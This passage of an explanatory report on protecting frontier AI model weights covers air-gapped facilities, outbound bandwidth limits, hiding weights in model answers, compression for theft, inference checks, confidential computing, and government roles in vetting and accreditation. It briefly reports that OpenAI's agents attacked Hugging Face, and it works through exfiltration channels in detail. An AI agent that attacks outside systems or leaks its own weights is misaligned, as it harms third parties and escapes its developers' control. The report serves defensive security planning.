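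A company could also let models do the testing, which would remove most of that delay, but it would then depend on models to approve the code that handles the weights. The draft warns that attackers may design inputs to deceive such reviewers. Automated research therefore makes an air gap tolerable only if the company can trust automated review or its rivals accept similar limits. A government-backed project might also accept the delay, as weapons laboratories do.

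Another approach is to keep research out of the most protected building. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, proposes treating the data centre as a "factory" with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, strict limits on what comes in and very few people on site. It would do work that can tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see limited benefit in the usual method of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

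A factory suits a long training run with a settled method. Researchers would develop the method elsewhere on smaller models, then send in the finished code and data. Their laboratory would also need strong protection because it would hold the ideas behind the model, but its rules could be looser because it would never hold the full weights. The design is less suited to reinforcement learning, where engineers often adjust the tasks as the model improves.

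A company has to decide to train behind an air gap before it orders equipment. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. A data hall designed for remote maintenance, outside power signals and constant software changes would be hard to air-gap later.

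## Could a model answer requests without its weights getting out?

A model's answers have to leave the computer that runs it, and the path they take can also carry the weights. An intruder who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies, just as malware can hide data in reports that pass through a cross-domain guard. An accomplice with a customer account can then collect the replies and reassemble the file. A provider can't close this path without ending the service. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres every day.

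The defender's main advantage is size, because a leading model's weights are far larger than any answer it gives.

### A deliberately slow exit

Thiergart and colleagues build on this advantage in the SL5 draft by putting a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, because an intruder who takes over a server could change a software setting. The limit should hold even if every other control fails and nobody notices the theft. The thief then needs

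time = size of the weights / outward rate.

At 1 megabyte per second, copying the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes

2,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes per second it takes 6.3 years, by which time newer models will probably have overtaken the stolen one.

The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than what users need. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so an internal service that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs 40 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 1.6 years. A public service that produces a million tokens a second needs 4 megabytes per second, which is enough for a thief to copy the weights in under six days. The limit therefore suits a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers much better than one that sells access to millions of people.

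Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the draft suggests that a company remove this reasoning inside the enclave so that less data leaves. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the tokens, the internal service needs to send out only 4 kilobytes per second, and copying the weights at that rate would take about 16 years.

Uneven demand makes the weights easier to steal, because the company has to set the limit high enough for the busiest hour. If that hour needs three times the average, the limit has to be 120 kilobytes per second, and on average 80 of those go unused. A thief could send the weights out through this unused capacity in about 290 days without delaying anybody. Using the whole limit would be faster, but it would block every real answer, and users would complain within minutes.

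The draft leaves the size of the limit as an open question. It warns that companies will need other controls if a model's output is not much smaller than its weights.

### Smaller files and wider exits

A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model quick to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with a little extra training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its size. After repair, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 per cent of what the developer had used to train the model.

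The paper claims that thieves could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss, but the evidence is weaker for larger models. A model of 7 billion weights, compressed only about tenfold, fell from 70.5 per cent to 48.5 on the same test, although it had a much shorter repair. The case for 100 times or more rests largely on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and the researchers did not fully test what that model could still do. Still, a company setting a limit would be unwise to assume that a thief must take the full file:

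| Outward limit | Tokens per second it allows | Time to copy 2 TB | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kB per second | 2,500 | 6.3 years | 5 months |
| 40 kB per second | 10,000 | 1.6 years | 36 days |
| 1 MB per second | 250,000 | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 4 MB per second | 1 million | 6 days | 9 hours |

Pictures and sound need far more data than text, so a service that offers them gives a thief a wider exit. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker with 200,000 fake accounts on a public service, who hides stolen data in a tenth of everything those accounts receive. Each account gets ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 28.8 trillion bits, the theft takes

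28,800,000,000,000 / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days.

If each account also receives one picture a day, the time falls to 118 days. Adding half an hour of speech reduces it to six days. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32, which the researchers consider extreme, would reduce it further to under five hours. These times describe a bad case because the number of accounts and the hidden share are the highest values the researchers consider plausible.

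A quicker theft is also likelier to succeed. If the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, the chance that a text-only theft finishes unnoticed is

0.999<sup>6,000</sup> ≈ 0.25 per cent

without compression. With 32-fold compression the theft takes 188 days, and the chance rises to about 83 per cent. One remedy is to generate pictures and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the main model's weights send out only text.

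A company that runs the same model in several enclaves has to set the limit for all the copies together. If ten enclaves each had their own limit of 40 kilobytes per second, an intruder who had got into all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 58 days instead of 1.6 years. A smaller model may also need a lower limit, since 100 billion weights take up only 200 gigabytes and could be copied out in a tenth of the time needed for a trillion.

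AI agents are even harder to confine, because they send requests to outside websites and run programs as well as returning text. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay.

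### Checking the answers

A company can make hidden messages rarer by checking whether its servers gave the answers the model would have given. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to pick one. If the random numbers come from a known starting value, or seed, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and should pick the same token. A different token may mean that somebody is sending data through the choice of tokens.

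The two servers' outputs do not always match, even when neither server has been compromised. Rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and an attacker can hide data in those choices. In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 per cent of the normal capacity. For a one-terabyte model whose service sends out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that this would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200 days, which gives staff time to find the intruder before all the weights are out.

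The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has another machine to protect, although this one does not have to communicate with customers. The method also detects only answers that differ from what the model would produce. If someone had trained the model itself to reveal secrets, both servers would give the same answer and the check would miss the leak.

Checking also fails to stop small leaks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) concludes that checking can limit the channel but not remove it. Some simulated attackers knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, and the detector did not catch them within 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing 10,000 tokens a second would leak 300 bits per second. That rate would leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than a second,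 although two terabytes would take nearly 1,700 years.

Data can also leave in the timing of packets or in their address fields, where a check of the text will not detect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device to remove these channels from a cluster's external links. The device is still a design, and the paper's estimate of development cost covers only a demonstration version.

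### Keys, ideas and imitation

A speed limit on outgoing data does not protect keys or research ideas, which are small enough to leak in a fraction of a second even at 10 kilobytes per second. Companies have to store keys in hardware that never releases them, and limit who and what can read the ideas.

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by opening an account, asking many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This is called distillation. A billion tokens of answers take up 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the size of the 2-terabyte model. The internal service described above would send out that much in 28 hours of normal work. Neither a speed limit nor a check on the server would reveal the copying, because the rival receives exactly the answers the service is supposed to give.

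In their review of earlier research, Brown and colleagues write that models trained to imitate another model typically perform significantly worse than the original. Researchers have recovered exact weights through a public interface, but only for a very simple classifier in 2016 and for the final layer of a larger model in 2024. The imitator also needs computers and a reasonably good model to start from. But the imitator may want only one skill, such as writing code, and would not mind if the copy were worse at everything else.

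Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. Removing the reasoning from answers helps here too, since it hides the intermediate steps that an imitator would most like to copy. A public provider can also check who its customers are and limit how much each can ask, though a determined rival can spread questions over many accounts. A company that lets only its own staff use the model mostly avoids the problem, as long as they cannot take large collections of answers home.

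### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data leaves the computing environments that hold its weights. It expected the limits eventually to become so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. This wording suggests that the limits were not yet that low. The company's accompanying report lists the controls among its defences against non-state attackers.

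OpenAI has been less specific. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as relying on "egress controls" among other layers of defence. That phrase could equally mean a limit on how fast data leaves or a list of addresses to which servers may send data. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and further controlling access to its weights. Those steps are useful because they restrict where data can go and who can reach it, but they do not slow a theft of the weights through the model's answers.

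Neither company's statement gives a rate, and outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take without knowing both the rate and the size of the model. The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. Thiergart observed in 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where a limit at the edge of a data centre doesn't protect them.

### RAND's sealed data centre

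Both companies run general-purpose data centres and add controls to them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a new kind of building that does nothing except run finished models, and aims to meet Security Level 5 from the start. The design has three main elements:

- Partitions divide the system into separate parts, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the others.
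- Data diodes link the parts.
- Formally verified protocols govern what the parts may exchange. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires for every possible input, while ordinary testing can try only some of them.

Proofs become much harder as a system grows, so RAND wants small, purpose-built components with as few features as possible. The software also stays fixed, which makes sense because a change could invalidate a proof.

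A diode that let answers out would also let out anything hidden in them, so its data rate would need a limit too. The proofs cover only the design, and a factory might still deliver a chip that differs from it. They also cover only the properties in the specification. If the specification doesn't require the timing of answers to be independent of secret data, a verified component could still leak that data through its timing.

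RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these centres unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is the least obvious fit of the three, because a service with delays and interruptions, like the "factory" that Comer and Young proposed, would suit an analyst who can leave a batch of reports to run overnight but not a dispatcher during a flood. The centres would be least suited to a commercial chatbot that browses the web and changes every few weeks.

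RAND says developers could build such centres today with proven technologies. But it also recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so "proven" probably describes the components rather than a complete centre that somebody has tried to break into.

### Running a model on a computer you don't trust

Services that must stay connected have another option, confidential computing, which tries to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how it can work for AI models. The process runs roughly like this:

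1. The model's owner encrypts the weights before sending them to the server.
2. As the server starts, its hardware measures the software it is loading and signs the result with a secret key. This signed record is called an attestation.
3. A key service compares the record with the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the operating system can't read.
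5. Users can encrypt their questions so that only this area can read them, and it encrypts the answers before they leave.

Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers could make the fourth step unnecessary, but they are not yet practical for models of this size.

The method lets a developer run a model on someone else's computers without handing over the weights. NVIDIA has published a design for companies that want to use a proprietary model in their own buildings, and says the developer would keep exclusive control of the weights. In a government's own classified data centre, this could protect both the developer's model and the government's questions.

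Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave several risks outside the scope of their paper. It covers only how finished models are run, so an unprotected backup or an intrusion during training could still expose the weights. It doesn't cover the links between accelerators, although a large model has to run on several at once. The arrangement also depends on the service provider to guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key, since a thief could use it to forge an attestation and receive the weights.

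Physical attacks are the largest gap in confidential computing for a developer worried about state attackers. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that RAND's 2024 study strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. But RAND requires the protected area to resist physical attack, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products exclude such attacks from the threats they address. A buyer who relies on today's products therefore still needs guards and a secure room, and loses much of the benefit of confidential computing if the computers are in a customer's building.

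Attestation also shows only which software the server loaded, not whether that software has flaws. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved program can read the weights inside the protected area and send them out in the answers. A speed limit would still slow the theft, so the two measures work better together. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of its effort to protect its weights.

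Large developers also have to repeat the work for each type of chip. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with its own security design. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they can attack whichever design is weakest.

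## Who would build, inspect and pay for such facilities?

An AI developer can build shielded rooms, hire guards and limit how fast data leaves its servers without much government help, but it needs a government to check job applicants against intelligence files or shoot down drones. How well a private company can protect its models therefore depends partly on what help a state will provide, and on what terms.

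Most buyers of such facilities today are governments, and contractors build for them. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project from July 2026 in which CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for American intelligence and defence agencies. Those agencies can supply the clearances and accreditation, but a developer protecting its own research has no customer to do so.

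### What only a state can supply

Companies most clearly need government help with vetting, because they lack the government's files and legal powers. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law and points to nuclear power as a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators, most of them private companies, to vet anyone who enters sensitive areas unescorted, and the operators get criminal records from the FBI for this vetting.

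A company also needs to know who is trying to recruit its staff. Intelligence agencies sometimes find out, but they can pass on a classified warning only to people with clearances. Nevo wants the agencies to issue regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, and to speed up clearances for key people in the industry.

The same proposal includes quarterly test attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The agencies would use undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and an insider's credentials. Commercial testers can do some of this, but they don't have a spy agency's stock of undisclosed software flaws. The government also has anti-tamper technology that it has been reluctant to share, and it controls the supply of Type 1 encryptors.

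Some attacks need a military response. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that in March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Security standards for companies do not cover air defence, and companies cannot threaten a foreign state with retaliation. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked as the most important.

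State help is no guarantee, however. IAPS points out that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

### A company that inspects itself

When the government approves a SCIF, someone outside the project takes responsibility for that approval. Under the intelligence agencies' standard *ICS 705-2*, the accreditation letter is a formal statement on behalf of the agency's head, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center may send its own assessors. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief approves the room. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how that compares with government accreditation.

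A certificate is worth something only if the inspector fails bad rooms. Suppose that half of all rooms are sound and that every inspector passes those. If a company's own chief also passes 80 per cent of the unsound ones, the chance that a certified room is sound is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 per cent,

which is hardly better than before the inspection. An outsider who passes only 10 per cent of the unsound rooms raises it to 91 per cent. The percentages are invented, but a lenient inspection can do real harm, because managers may move the weights into a room that they would otherwise have distrusted.

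The case for self-certification rests mostly on speed. A company's own chief knows the building and can approve it within days, while contractors have reported waiting 12 to 18 months for government approval. The chief's judgment would be more reliable if someone outside the company could check it. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that, with only about five leading AI developers, government-run safety assessments of AI models could be faster and more independent than assessments by a private industry built from scratch. The same argument applies to buildings, since there would be few of them, but only if the government can find inspectors, and it already has trouble filling its TEMPEST posts.

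Thiergart and colleagues name three ways a company might get government help with vetting staff: a classified contract, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law. Only a classified contract works within the existing system, because it makes staff eligible for ordinary clearances. But it covers people who need classified information for that contract, which may leave out most of the researchers who have access to the weights.

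### What governments have done so far

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. These centres would be for military and intelligence use and were meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

A year later NIST took a first step by publishing a draft, SP 800-239. NIST wrote it with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took comments from 27 July to 25 September 2026. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to find gaps. It covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, so the draft omits nearly everything that distinguishes a SCIF from an ordinary server room. The draft is voluntary for private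 companies, and it does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree.

Voluntary guidance from NIST can become compulsory. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the final text may be written into federal contracts. That happened to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft builds on.

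The missing parts may be in development. At a workshop NIST (2026) held on 22 and 23 July, Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI presented a framework for an AI data-centre security standard, and RAND presented a standard for SL3. The SL5 Task Force discussed its draft and "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF rules to AI data centres and their work areas. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues the SCIF rules, gave the opening remarks. None of these talks created an obligation.

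Other federal action in 2026 has dealt with the models more than the buildings. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the June executive order told an NSA-led group to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". On 16 October CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published ten practices for incidents during training and testing with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. These practices are also voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

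Some binding rules already affect data centres. WilmerHale lists government review of foreign investments and of property deals near military bases, a Justice Department programme on data security, and export controls. These rules restrict who may invest and where chips and data may go, but they do not set requirements for wall thickness or technicians' background checks.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a technical baseline for Europe, a specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The specification forbids remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, separates customers who share an accelerator, and requires platforms to protect models during storage, transmission and processing. These requirements are sensible for a commercial cloud, but the published outline does not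 cover spies on the staff. In Britain, a University of Bristol speaker at the NIST workshop described applying the national cyber agency's general assessment framework to an AI supercomputer. The framework was not written for AI, but a public laboratory can start with it instead of waiting for a special standard.

### Who should lead?

Nevo proposes a national sprint over two to three years, coordinated from the White House. To preserve "optionality", the government would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to require them. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would first support small centres that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. These would test the designs and could protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private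 partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories.

Gekker and colleagues agree that no single company can handle state attackers. They propose spreading the work more widely, through shared threat intelligence, vetting adapted to AI, protocols for auditing companies, and public investment in measures that no company can justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, and they acknowledge that their advice could enlarge that market. Independent reviewers knew of this conflict when they assessed the paper. The conflict is a reason for caution about how much auditing to buy, but the claim about state attackers does not depend on it.

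IAPS recommends starting with a lower standard, based on current best practice, and adding stages until facilities that meet it can stop sophisticated states. Even the first stage would be useful, because governments could write it into purchases and export licences, and companies could show insurers and investors what they had achieved. But a company might meet the first stage with a data hall that it cannot later shield, so buildings designed for the early stages need to reserve space and structural capacity for the later ones.

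These proposals mostly differ in scale. The harder choice is who checks the companies and what happens when one fails. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance schemes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four options for AI:

| Option | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
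|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Penalties, up to suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Outside assessor | Loss of the authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditor, then a committee | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
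| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the researchers advise choosing an option according to how dangerous one expects AI to become. Only the first option aims to stop states. Wiley Rein expects voluntary guidance to become part of federal contracts, which resembles the second option. That option would have little influence on a developer that doesn't need government customers, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research may need few customers at all. Congress would probably have to legislate to bring every leading developer to SL5.

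### Cost and who bears it

Companies can object that they would be paying for a public benefit. Nevo and IAPS turn the same fact into an argument for government action. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everybody else $18 billion, and that $1 billion a year of extra security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 per cent to 5. The developer's expected saving is

0.15 × $2 billion = $300 million,

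so it declines. For society as a whole the saving is 0.15 × $20 billion = $3 billion, three times the cost. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays alone falls behind rivals that don't.

A subsidy would solve the problem, but taxpayers would then be paying to protect trade secrets from which private shareholders profit. A rule binding every leading developer would remove the competitive disadvantage without a subsidy, but it would not help against foreign rivals, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could shut out small firms. Cost is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Nevo's figure is in the tens of billions, while IAPS says American companies planned to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude that the federal government must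 treat the developers' security as its own responsibility and not as a private business decision.

### Foreign staff, secrecy and power

A citizens-only rule would shut out many AI researchers, and the SL5 draft still has no settled way to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that vetting can be based on risk instead of nationality. It cites section 126.18 of the American arms-export rules, which permits certain transfers to foreign nationals if they hold a clearance from the host government, or if their employer screens them for substantive contacts with particular countries, such as regular travel there. This is a workable precedent for many jobs, but it is weaker for the custodians of the weights, since a patient intelligence service would choose a recruit with no such contacts.

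Isolation could also reduce outside scrutiny. Safety findings often reveal something about how a model works, so a company that guards its research as well as its weights may publish less. Government involvement can add further secrecy. De Mooy criticised the NSA-led framework on those grounds, although it concerns access to models, not isolated facilities. Vetted auditors can partly address the problem by working inside the facility and publishing their conclusions without details that would help a thief. The October practices recommend independent evaluators and early public disclosure of incidents where appropriate, but a company can ignore both recommendations. Academic researchers would lose more than auditors would, because they need to repeat one another's experiments.

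The objection about government power is the hardest to answer with a technical measure. If the government owned the only buildings secure enough for the strongest models, officials could decide who trained models there and for what purpose. Accreditation would give them similar leverage over private buildings. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over contract terms makes this concern plausible.

Leaving everything to the companies concentrates power too. A few executives would control the most capable models, in facilities that their own employees had certified. In Nevo's government-owned centres, the government would share daily control with private operators, but a contractor can do little to oppose the government that owns the site. Legislation could require published criteria for accreditation, a right of appeal and reports to Congress. Accrediting more than one site, under more than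 one operator, would also help. These safeguards would add some cost and delay, but they seem worth it for buildings that might hold the most valuable software in the world.

### A sealed data centre that a rival can inspect

Isolation has another possible use, in which the owner invites foreign inspectors in. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to limit certain uses of AI. Each would want to check the other's data centres, and neither would let the other see its weights, code or customers' data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to do both. It would work roughly like this:

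1. Simple devices tap the network cables inside the data centre and compute a hash of each piece of work that the accelerators do. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the full records.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and ask to have the matching records examined.
3. The owner loads those records into an air-gapped computer on the site. If the owner has altered one, its hash no longer matches.
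4. The computer repeats the work, confirms that the record is genuine and tests it against the agreement.
5. It releases only an answer in a form that both sides have approved, such as "permitted" or "not permitted".

The confidential records never leave the building, even when encrypted. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because separate machines from different sources repeat the important calculations and compare the results. The only parts both must trust are simple analogue components that each side can inspect.

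Random sampling works because a cheat usually has to cheat many times. If inspectors examine one piece of work in 1,000, a single forbidden job has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping. With 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance that at least one turns up in the sample is

1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 99.3 per cent.

Cankaya assumes that a government that has signed an agreement wants to avoid being caught breaking it. The government will be deterred if the probability of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if exposed, exceeds what it hopes to gain by cheating.

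False alarms are a serious difficulty. If the system made a million checks a day and one in a million failed because of a hardware fault, inspectors would see about one apparent violation a day. A cheat could blame the hardware for a real violation, and a suspicious government might treat a fault as a breach and abandon the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps for investigating a failed check, with each step revealing a little more information, until they can tell whether a fault or cheating caused it.

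The plan still needs much of the physical security of a SCIF. Guards or cameras would record everyone who entered and every device they touched. The inspectors' sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sound, and could transmit only an alarm. The owner would get a copy of everything the taps transmitted, so that a doctored tap could not leak secrets unnoticed. But the room would contain foreign equipment, which it was built to keep out, and the SCIF and SL5 rules make no provision for that.

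Cankaya wants a system that fits existing data centres within weeks or months and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1 per cent. These are only targets, because nobody has yet built the whole design, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the paper, especially in its description of possible attacks. The taps also reveal nothing about undeclared data centres, so the two governments would need other evidence to find them, such as records of chip sales or satellite images of large power connections.
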